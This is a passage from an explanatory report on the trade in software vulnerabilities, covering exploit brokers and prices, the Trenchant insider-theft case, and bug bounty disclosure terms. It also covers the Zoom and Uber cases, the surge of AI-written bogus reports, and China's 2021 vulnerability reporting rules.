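A sale starts with a researcher who reads through a product's code for mistakes. One exploit seldom achieves much on a modern phone, so firms link several into a chain that gets past each layer of protection. Building a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes between six and 18 months of full-time work, according to interviewees, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. The buyer may then require tests of how often the exploit fails. Testing gives the product's maker more time to find the flaw, and the tester may be one of the seller's competitors.

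Next the researcher has to find a customer. Few outsiders know which official to call, so many researchers sell to an exploit broker, which resells mostly to governments. The broker may sell to another broker or to a defence contractor, which may then sell to an agency. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who usually trade single exploits, from resellers, who repackage a finished spying product with training and support. The brief, also for the Atlantic Council, draws on anonymous roundtables and interviews in late 2025 with people from the industry, including some intermediaries.

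Those participants said that each broker adds 10 to 15% to the price. But a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000 and the final customer might pay between $750,000 and $1 million. At 15% a step, it would take more than 14 sales to turn $100,000 into $750,000. Either some intermediaries take much more, or the customer is paying for a finished, tested product and the researcher sold only part of one. At least one reseller has taken a large margin, adding nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to Poland's anti-corruption bureau.

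Some brokers publish the maximum prices they will pay. Red Hot Cyber reports that Zerodium offered up to $1 million for iPhone hacking tools when it started in 2015, and that its rival Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for similar tools in 2018. By September 2019, Zerodium was offering up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain that needed no click from the victim, and up to $2 million for the iPhone equivalent, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top price for either kind of phone from $200,000 to $20 million in September 2023 and said that "the end user is a non-NATO country", SecurityWeek reported.

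Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. For WhatsApp and iMessage exploits, SC Media reports $3 million to $5 million, while Red Hot Cyber reports up to $8 million. These are advertised prices, and an ordinary seller should not expect the top figure.

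Buyers and sellers now keep secrets from each other. Sellers often do not know whether a broker has sold their exploit to several governments, and buyers often do not know who wrote it. Roundtable participants told Roberts and colleagues that some brokers sell the same exploit to different customers. If two customers have the same exploit, the seller can say that another researcher found the flaw independently, and the buyer cannot easily check. Some agency officials will not say which product they want to break into, and some used to buy a firm's whole catalogue to hide the one item they needed. DeSombre Bernsen thinks rising prices have made buying whole catalogues less common.

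Many of the contracts are classified. A firm needs government clearance to bid for them, and its staff may need clearances too, which foreigners generally cannot hold. Small firms and foreign researchers therefore sell through contractors that have the clearances. The government pays for these intermediaries, and the person who found the flaw has less contact with anyone who could say how an agency is using it. The United States reviews the flaws it buys and eventually tells the software's vendor about some of them.

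A small firm that sells exploits may depend on one or two sales a year, and a single faulty bug could bankrupt it. Several sellers told DeSombre Bernsen that agencies become possessive, and that they avoided offering even unrelated exploits to a second agency for fear of annoying the first. No contract required this, but the sellers depended on a few sources of money, and the same kind of dependence kept academics from signing Dan Geer's report on Microsoft. DeSombre Bernsen also reports that most people leave the work within a decade for less risky jobs in security.

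Buyers also influence what researchers study. They mostly want ways into iPhones and Android phones, so brokers look for those and pay little for anything else. One roundtable participant said that "all eyes are trained on the same targets". Freelance exploit writers can work on any product, but exploits for only a few products will earn enough to pay for a year's work.

Intermediaries also help buyers get around legal barriers. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, bought Israeli surveillance equipment through resellers based in Hungary and Thailand. In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker. Roberts and colleagues want brokers who bid for government cyber contracts to disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. This would tell agencies more about where their exploits came from, but it would not alert users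 of the affected products to the flaws.

### The Peter Williams case

Peter Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, and later joined the business that became Trenchant. The US defence contractor L3Harris formed Trenchant from two Australian exploit firms it acquired in 2018. Trenchant sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies, so its customers depended on it to keep anyone else from getting the tools.

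In April 2022 Williams opened an email account as "John Taylor" and offered one of Trenchant's tools to Operation Zero. He signed a contract worth about $240,000, according to *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* in the newsletter Zero Day. Over the next three years he sold eight exploits or parts of exploits, each under a written contract. He was promised more than $4 million in cryptocurrency in total and received at least $1.3 million.

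Court papers in the case contain a rare description of payment terms. The contracts generally called for a first payment once the buyer had checked that the code worked, and further payments for as long as it kept working. Williams's last contract, in June 2025, promised $300,000 first and two later instalments of $100,000. In another, he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which could mean altering an exploit after the vendor changed its software. These terms partly solved the problem Miller described, that a seller cannot forget what he has sold. A seller waiting for an instalment loses money if the vendor finds out about the flaw, so he has a reason to keep quiet and even to help defeat the fix.

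Another contract, from December 2023, was for $2 million, an amount the court papers describe as consistent with a bounty the buyer had advertised that September. This was a tenth of the $20 million maximum Operation Zero was advertising for a full phone exploit chain, though the tools Williams sold were often only components.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied the tools to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. In October 2024, the month he became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company opened an investigation and had Williams oversee the employee in charge of it. The investigation found no intrusion, and Trenchant dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who denied stealing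 anything.

Williams confessed in August 2025, when FBI agents showed him their evidence. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). The department put his employer's loss at $35 million, a figure that seems to rest largely on Williams's own estimate to the FBI of what two of the tools were worth. Zero Day reported in May that the court had ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed.

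The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day Williams was sentenced. This was the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). Officials said that Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had seen signs of this when he found that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he went on to sell at least one more tool. His lawyer argued that prosecutors could not prove he knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian government. This defence is narrow because Operation Zero openly advertised its Russian clientele.

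The case shows that one trusted employee could defeat a supplier's promise to sell only to approved governments, and that the company took two and a half years to notice. It is much weaker evidence about resale in general, because Williams stole from his employer. It does not show how often brokers break exclusivity agreements or whether agencies lose the tools they buy. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing. The charge protected the contractor's property rather than the people whose phones the tools could open, so prosecutors could not have used it against an independent researcher who sold his own discovery to the same broker.

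A second leak may have done more damage. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit it had seen in several campaigns during 2025. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that Russian spies used it in Ukraine and that Chinese criminals had it too. Two former L3Harris employees, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), said Trenchant had built at least part of it. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* post cautioned that nobody had established how the kit escaped, so it is unclear whether Williams was responsible for this leak as well.

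### Whether the market leaves flaws unfixed

Bruce Schneier objected to the trade long before these leaks. In a 2012 essay, *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, he argued that hunting for flaws had made software safer because finders had reasons to disclose what they found, and disclosure led to fixes. Buyers who wanted to use the flaws gave finders a reason to keep them secret. He also worried that programmers might plant flaws in order to sell them.

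Some sellers acknowledged keeping flaws from vendors. Bekrar, then head of the French exploit firm Vupen, told Forbes in 2012 that he would not tell Google how to break into its Chrome browser, even for $1 million, because he wanted to keep the technique for his customers. Vupen defended itself by saying it sold only to governments it considered trustworthy. Other sellers set different limits. Thomas Lim, founder of the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC, said in 2014 that he would have no problem selling to the Chinese government. Some of the researchers DeSombre Bernsen interviewed stay in the trade because they believe in the mission and want their work to do good.

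Miller's paper suggests another answer, that vendors had created the problem by not paying. In 2007 a researcher could give a flaw to most vendors for nothing or sell it to somebody else. Schneier feared that the market would divert flaws from vendors. If the money led people to look for flaws that nobody would otherwise have found, the market did not divert those flaws, but nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done without the money. Miller's own case gives Schneier some support, because Miller found his flaw one evening in 2005, before he knew what to do with it.

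The risk to the public when an agency keeps a flaw secret depends largely on how long the flaw stays secret and how likely somebody else is to find it. If rediscovery is rare, the public is exposed mainly to the agency itself, but if it is common, criminals and foreign spies probably have the flaw too, and the agency's silence leaves everybody open to them.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got rare access to a private collection and studied more than 200 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits survived an average of 6.9 years after the discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the collection.

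The same year, Schneier, Trey Herr and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock: Estimating Vulnerability Rediscovery*. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Chrome and Android, and concluded that 15 to 20% of them were found independently by two or more people within a year.

Both numbers are probably biased, Ablon and Bogart's downward and Herr's upward. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any spy agency that secretly held the same flaw. Their collection also came from specialists, who may look in places where others do not. Herr and his co-authors relied on flaws that people had reported to vendors, and many of those people were searching the same products with similar tools. The rate for a government's stock may fall somewhere in between. Miller took the loss of the PowerPoint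 sale as proof that rediscovery happens, contrary to a scholar who had called it vanishingly unlikely. One case cannot show how often it happens, but DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said in 2025 that independent discoveries of the same flaw were becoming more common as researchers crowded onto the products of a few large companies.

RAND's estimate of how long flaws stay secret supports Schneier's main complaint, because a vendor that doesn't know about a flaw for seven years loses seven years in which it could have fixed it. RAND's low rediscovery rate supports the sellers' defence, though the rival estimate weakens it. Neither rate accounts for theft, and the Russian buyer got Trenchant's flaws from Williams without having to rediscover them.

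### A grant that allowed publication

Government money did not always require secrecy. In 2011 Peiter Zatko, formerly Mudge of the L0pht, started Cyber Fast Track at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme gave small, quick contracts to hackers and small firms that could not have managed the usual defence paperwork. Researchers proposed their own projects and kept the commercial rights to the results, while the government received the right to use them.

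One recipient was Miller. He and Chris Valasek used a DARPA grant of more than $80,000 to study the computers in a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape. They could interfere with the steering and brakes from a laptop plugged into the car. In August 2013 they presented the work at DEF CON and released their paper, data and code. Seven years earlier, Miller had sold an exploit to another part of the government for $50,000, and it was worth that price only if he kept it secret.

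This is good evidence that a military funder could leave publication to the researcher. It does not prove that every recipient felt equally free, and the programme was short-lived. It stopped taking proposals in 2013, around the time Zatko left for Google. DARPA could offer generous terms because it was paying for knowledge about security, which kept its value after publication. An agency that needs a working phone exploit cannot offer the same terms, because publication would destroy the value of what it bought. In 2025 DeSombre Bernsen recommended that the Pentagon fund new vulnerability research centres to supply exploits. A researcher there could expect terms closer to those of Miller's sale in 2006.

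## Bug bounties and the price of a vendor's permission

Vendors also paid for flaws, usually much less than governments did. They meant to fix what they bought, so they had no lasting need for secrecy. But many vendors used the payment to control what the finder could publish, even after the fix.

### From Netscape to the Pentagon

In 1995 Netscape, whose web browser led the market, offered cash to people who reported serious security flaws in a test version of the browser. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) credits Netscape with starting bug bounties. Few companies followed. Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, began paying for flaws in 2004.

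Security firms paid finders when vendors would not. iDefense started buying flaws in 2002, and TippingPoint, a maker of network security equipment, set up the Zero Day Initiative to do the same in 2005. Both gave the flaws to the vendors for free and published them once a fix was out. They earned the money back from their own customers, who got an early warning or a filter that blocked attacks while everyone else waited for the fix. Finders who sold to these firms gave up control over when the flaw was published, but they could expect it to come out eventually because the firms used publication to advertise themselves.

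Most vendors still offered only credit for reported flaws. In March 2009, at the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". Miller had sold an exploit to a US agency three years earlier. They argued that vendors paid employees and consultants to look for flaws and should not expect outsiders to do the same work for free. The L0pht had pressured vendors by threatening to publish, while Miller and his colleagues did so by withholding reports. Their campaign did not settle what vendors might ask for in return for payment.

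Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010 and extended the offer to its websites later that year. Microsoft, which had long refused to pay, offered up to $100,000 in 2013 for new ways around the protections built into Windows. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, run programmes for vendors. In 2016 the Pentagon used HackerOne to let registered hackers test some of its public websites. More than 1,400 signed up, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. By 2025 Google alone was paying $17 million a year, more than double what it paid four years earlier, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

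### One report, from scope to publication

A vendor opens a programme by writing a policy that sets its scope, meaning the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the vendor will accept. Researchers choose which programme to work on and for how long, whereas ISS assigned Michael Lynn to work on Cisco's routers. The scope still limits their choice, because work outside it earns nothing and may lose its legal protection. One bounty hunter pointed out to Akgul and colleagues that real attackers "don't have scopes".

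The researcher then submits a report of the flaw through the platform, with steps that let the vendor reproduce it. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, researchers may not post a demonstration video in public. They also assign to Bugcrowd "any and all of your Testing Results and rights thereto" before anyone has decided whether the flaw is real or worth paying for.

Staff at the vendor or the platform then triage, or sort, the reports. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at the software company check whether a report is a duplicate, falls outside the program's scope or describes an intended feature. They score the severity of valid reports on a standard scale and pass them to developers with a due date. Most reports probably do not get that far. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) explains that most reports to Google lead to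 no product bug.

The vendor also decides the payment. In its terms, Bugcrowd promises a reward only to the first person who reports a flaw, and only if the report leads to a code or configuration change. A researcher who spends a month on a flaw and reports it a day after someone else usually gets nothing. On HackerOne, vendors decide whether to pay "entirely at their discretion", and they set the amount. GitLab may pay part of the award at triage and the rest after 30 days, even if the fix is unfinished, so researchers don't have to wait as long.

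The last step is permission to publish. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which the platform last updated in July 2026, give the vendor a choice of settings:

| Setting | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|
| Default | Within 30 days, if neither side objects and the vendor has resolved the flaw. Reports closed for any other reason need both sides' agreement. |
| Mutual agreement | Only if the vendor approves the request |
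| Disabled | Not at all, unless the vendor makes an exception |
| Private programme, by invitation only | Not at all by default. HackerOne advises anyone who wants to publish to stay out. |

Under every setting, a vendor can keep a report secret by refusing permission to publish, even if it has rejected the report. With disclosure disabled, a vendor can tell a researcher that a finding is not a vulnerability, pay nothing for it and still forbid publication. Bugcrowd also applies its disclosure policies to rejected reports. It advises researchers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the vendor instead.

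HackerOne has narrowed its last-resort option for finders to publish without the vendor's agreement. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* of July 2019, a finder could publish after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline. The 2026 version lets the finder publish only if the vendor has ignored a formal request for 180 days, despite reminders at least every 30 days, and only if the vendor's policy does not prohibit it. A vendor can therefore now keep a report secret by refusing the request. The rules provide for disclosure requests only on closed reports, so the 180 days may never start if the vendor leaves the report open. The vendor's own policy also took precedence over the 2019 guidelines, so the change matters most where that policy doesn't mention publishing without its agreement.

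Bugcrowd calls its recommended policy for public programmes "coordinated disclosure", but it uses the phrase more narrowly than most people do. The finder and the company must agree on the date and on how much to reveal, and the finder needs the company's explicit permission to disclose. If a programme's brief has no disclosure policy, or an ambiguous one, both sides must assume that disclosure is not allowed.

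Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center publicly questioned these defaults. Bugcrowd replied that it was "pro-disclosure" and would try to talk customers out of secrecy on public programmes, but would support them if they insisted. It defended secrecy in private programmes by comparing them to penetration tests, which companies have always commissioned in confidence. That argument is reasonable for a private test of a bank's internal systems, but weaker for a public programme covering software that millions of people use, because those people did not hire the tester and may want to know what was wrong.

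Some bounties don't give the vendor this veto. Reports to Chrome's programme become public automatically 14 weeks after Google marks the flaw as fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that HackerOne ran for open-source software, went further and rewarded disclosure. Under rules that HackerOne (2026) replaced this year, it paid only for flaws that a project had already fixed and disclosed in an advisory naming the finder.

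### Jonathan Leitschuh and Zoom

In March 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that a website could put a Mac user into a Zoom video call with the camera on, without the user's permission. Silicon Republic reports that he first tried to reach Zoom's security team on Twitter on 8 March and got no answer. On 26 March he sent Zoom a report that proposed a quick fix and set a 90-day deadline for public disclosure.

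Zoom took ten days to confirm the flaw, according to Leitschuh's account, which Changelog's *Zoom's zero day bug bounty write-up* reproduces. The first real meeting about a patch took place on 11 June. A Santa Clara University teaching case that uses his timeline says he spotted ways around Zoom's planned fix during that call. Leitschuh put the meeting 18 days before the deadline, but 90 days from 26 March ended on 24 June, only 13 days after the meeting. By either count, most of the 90 days had passed before Zoom discussed a solution with him.

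Zoom offered him a bounty if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He turned it down because the policy would have stopped him from publishing even after a patch, according to his timeline, quoted in LARGnet's *Responsible Zero Day Disclosure*. He published on 8 July, two weeks after his deadline.

Zoom's chief information security officer, Richard Farley, called the flaw's risk low because users could choose their camera settings and it would be "readily apparent" to them that they had joined a meeting. The company knew of no attacks. CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission* reported that Zoom, in the same statement, promised an update that Friday to make it easier to keep cameras off by default. The timing suggests that publication of the flaw hurried the company, although Zoom had already been working on part of the problem.

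Leitschuh could refuse Zoom's terms because he had no contract with the company and did not need its money. Zoom could withhold only the bounty, whereas Cisco and ISS could take Lynn to court over his employer's research. A researcher who had found the same flaw through a private bounty programme would have agreed to secrecy before starting, and nobody outside Zoom would have heard about the flaw.

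### Uber's payment to intruders

Uber hid a crime by presenting it as a bug bounty. The facts come from the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), an appeal by Uber's former chief security officer. In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and found login keys to the company's data. They downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Sullivan had testified to the agency.

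Sullivan and a group of staff got the hackers to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as "research" under Uber's bounty programme. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. They first signed with pseudonyms, then again with their real names after Uber identified them. Nobody told the FTC. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, learned the truth in 2017, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

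A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony). His lawyers argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeal judges upheld the conviction, holding that Uber could not make an illegal intrusion legal by approving it afterwards. In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026) reported that he was still seeking review in June.

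During the appeal, Judge Ana de Alba asked when a bug bounty turns into "unauthorized hush money", Courthouse News reported. The prosecutor pointed to Uber's own rules, which barred the use of a login key to download data. In an ordinary bounty with a secrecy clause, by contrast, the finder follows the rules, takes no personal data and knows the terms in advance. Under the ruling, Uber could pay the hackers not to talk, but it could not use the agreement to escape its duty to tell a regulator. A company with no such duty could normally use a similar agreement to keep a flaw quiet without breaking any law.

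### What the hunters say

In *Bounty Everything*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens draw on interviews with hackers to describe bug bounty hunting as piecework. Companies pay for each bug under conditions that vary greatly between firms, and hunters lack the job security and access that permanent security staff have. Ellis and Stevens warn that a badly designed programme can prop up a business that ships faulty software quickly and relies on insecurely employed workers to find the faults. Interviews can show that hunters experience these problems, but not how common each one is.

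In 2019, Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug bounty hunters to list everything that affected their work, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor, and the team interviewed 24 people about their reasons. To compare the ratings, they used a model that gives each factor a "worth" and estimates the chance that a hunter ranks a factor of worth *a* above one of worth *b* as *a*/(*a* + *b*). Among the benefits of bounties, money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time. On Bugtraq in the 1990s, finders had mainly earned credit.

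Hunters gave little weight to permission to publish when choosing a programme, scoring it 0.027 against 0.156 for scope. Among the difficulties of the job, restrictive disclosure policies scored 0.041, against 0.130 for slow or missing replies. Yet hunters rated being able to read others' disclosed reports as the third most useful feature of a platform, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from public reports. Each hunter gains when others publish but loses little by joining a programme that forbids it. If everybody reasons this way, secrecy terms can spread even though few hunters like them.

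This is the best evidence that bounty payments weakened the norm of publishing, but it is limited by its sample. Akgul and colleagues found most of the 159 through public reports on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so their respondents had already accepted the platforms' terms. People who cared most about publishing may have stayed away, as Leitschuh's refusal suggests. The survey also doesn't show whether the money changed hunters' values or attracted people who had never cared about disclosure. Most respondents were under 30, too young to have taken part in the arguments on Bugtraq.

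The interviews raise more serious concerns about who decides disputes. Sixteen of the 24 hunters recalled disagreeing with a vendor's assessment of a bug, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. A hunter can ask the platform to mediate, but the platform generally cannot overrule the vendor. Four interviewees thought mediation was biased because the vendors pay the platforms. But nine blamed hunters for some of the friction, and several praised the platforms for explaining technical points to managers who had misunderstood them. Two said they sometimes left a possible flaw unreported to avoid an argument over scope, a silence that came from the market's rules rather than a contract.

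### The defence of bounties

Hunters cite legal protection as one of the main arguments for bounties. Many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees said working without one was risky, and eight recalled companies taking legal action against hunters. In 2000, someone who tested a company's website uninvited could only hope the owner would be grateful. A bounty policy gives testers written permission, although the company chooses its terms.

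Bounties also pay people who would struggle to get a security job in a rich country. Of the 159 hunters in the larger survey, 64 lived in South Asia and 14 in Southeast Asia, compared with 45 in North America and Europe. Wang and colleagues report that Google's programmes paid 632 researchers in 68 countries in 2023. Among the 115 survey respondents whose incomes the study lists, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties and 12 earned $75,000 or more. However, most respondents worked on bounties for less than 20 hours a week, and $30,000 is worth far more in much of South Asia than in California. Four interviewees kept a full-time job elsewhere for stability, so bounties were extra income and did not put their main salary at risk.

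The strongest quantitative evidence concerns how many flaws companies learn about. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared reports from January 2023 to June 2024 with those from the next six months, covering 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. They also followed two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, with 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers.

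After the July 2024 increase, the main programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, a rise of 37%. The total might have risen anyway, because a test for a sudden jump that month could not rule out chance. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month, with a jump at the time of the increase. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. The comparison programmes showed no significant change.

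After Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of very productive newcomers joined and established researchers turned to harder targets. This fits the view that money influences what professionals work on but makes little difference to people who report a bug they happened to notice. The findings also complicate the claim that bounties make everyone safer. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards at that time, so some of its gain may have come from drawing researchers away from other companies, and the study had no data on their work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also counted flaws reported, and a report protects nobody until the vendor fixes the flaw. Six of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed blamed duplicate reports on vendors that were slow to patch.

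None of these benefits requires the finder to stay silent after the fix. Chrome pays its finders and publishes their reports automatically, and the Internet Bug Bounty paid after disclosure. Defenders of secrecy terms can reply that some companies would offer no programme without them, and that a fixed flaw nobody hears about is better than an open one. Bugcrowd argued along these lines, saying it would accept secrecy on a public programme "in order to get the program rolling". This may be true of nervous companies running their first bounty, but it does not explain well why a large company with years of experience would insist on secrecy. Bugcrowd also gave no figures for how many customers would leave without such terms.

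### Reports written by AI

Bounties attract reports because finders risk only their time, and someone at the vendor has to check each report. This worked tolerably well while writing a plausible report took some skill. In 2025 people began using AI tools to write reports in bulk, and many of the flaws they described did not exist. Submitting a report now took almost no effort, but checking one took the vendor about as much work as before.

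Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, tried several ways to stop bad AI-assisted reports, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In January 2026 curl ended its bounty. Stenberg blamed people more than the tools, and he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending the bounty removed the reward for guessing, but also for people who had used AI well.

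Platforms and large companies had the same trouble. Computing reports that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. Google complained that month about a surge of AI-written reports, some describing invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In October it stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the freeze to invalid submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. Meanwhile, Google's own AI agents had been finding flaws that people had missed for years. A company that can search its own code this way has less need to pay outsiders, which may leave hunters with less bargaining power than they had in 2024.

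The Internet Bug Bounty closed for a different reason. It had run since 2013, giving 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw, and it accepted no new submissions from 27 March 2026. HackerOne wrote in its notice that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and more widely, and that the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". It did not complain of false reports, which had been Stenberg's problem. Volunteers on other projects faced real flaws that they had no time to fix, and more money for finders would have added to the backlog.

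The pause shows how little control a project could have over its own bounty. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had relied on the fund since 2016. The project explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that the decision was not its own and that, as a volunteer project, it had no budget to replace the money. It asked researchers to keep reporting flaws privately and said that its disclosure policy would stay the same. Researchers now follow the same rules but receive only credit, an arrangement the "No More Free Bugs" campaign had objected to in 2009.

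## When the state claims flaws by rule instead of buying them

An agency that buys an exploit pays to keep the vendor ignorant of the flaw. A government can instead require companies to report the flaws they learn about, which costs it very little. China has done this since September 2021. Under its rules, finders can still tell the vendor about a flaw and earn bounties and credit. But the government learns about the flaw within days of the vendor, often long before users have a fix. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, told Duo that the government was "piggybacking on the incentives that private companies are providing".

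When a government buys an exploit, it gets working code that may stay usable for years. A compulsory report describes a flaw that the vendor also knows about and will probably fix, so a spy agency has to write its own exploit and use it quickly. However, compulsory reporting lets the government collect far more flaws, and the people who found them cannot hold out for a better offer.

### Keeping Chinese hackers at home

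Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver, pays hackers who break into fully updated products, then gives the vendors the details. One Chinese team won 13% of the prize money in 2014, according to Benincasa (2024), *From World Champions to State Assets*. In 2017, teams from the Chinese technology companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent won nearly 80%.

By 2018 the Chinese government had barred Chinese researchers from hacking contests abroad. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) attributes the ban to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and dates it to 2017. The chief executive of Qihoo 360, a security firm, said around then that software flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Beijing Chaitin, another security firm, said it would give priority to a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency.

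The Tianfu Cup, a domestic contest, started in Chengdu in November 2018. At the 2021 event, hackers demonstrated 30 successful exploits against important American software, 40% more than at that year's Pwn2Own. More recent Chinese contests have added Chinese electric cars, phones and computers to the targets, Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2025).

People could still email a flaw to Apple or Microsoft after the ban. Until 2021 the state's databases received only what finders and companies chose to give them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft compulsory rules in June 2019, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). A month later, trade associations asked the ministry to follow the international standards for coordinated disclosure, in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity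 Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019).

### What the 2021 rules say

The industry ministry, the police ministry and China's internet regulator issued the final rules in July 2021. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out whom each one binds. These are the articles that matter most to researchers:

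| Article | Whom it covers | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone | Do not illegally collect, sell or publish information about flaws. |
| 7 | Vendors | Check a reported flaw, tell the supplier of any affected component at once, report to the industry ministry within two days, and fix the flaw promptly. |
| 9(1) | Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws | Do not publish before the vendor has a fix. Anyone who thinks earlier publication necessary must consult the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide and publish. |
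| 9(2) | The same | Do not publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are using. |
| 9(3) | The same | Do not exaggerate the danger. |
| 9(4) | The same | Do not publish tools made for exploiting flaws to endanger network security. |
| 9(5) | The same | Publish a fix or a precaution together with the flaw. |
| 9(6) | The same | Do not publish during major national events without the police ministry's consent. |
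| 9(7) | The same | Do not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. |
| 10 | Everyone | Reporting to the industry ministry and other state databases is encouraged. |

Much of Article 9 resembles what Microsoft wanted from researchers in 2001, but it is legally binding. A vendor can delay publication by never producing a fix, as it could under CERT's policy before October 2000. Finders who lost patience with CERT could post to Bugtraq, but a Chinese finder who wants to publish without a fix has to persuade two ministries.

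Article 9(7) also cuts researchers off from the foreign colleagues and coordinators who might have pressured a slow vendor. On its face, it would forbid selling a flaw to the Zero Day Initiative. Whether it covers foreign bounty platforms is less clear, since they receive reports on vendors' behalf. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer bug bounties, said that platforms wanting to keep their Chinese researchers might have to forward reports to the ministry.

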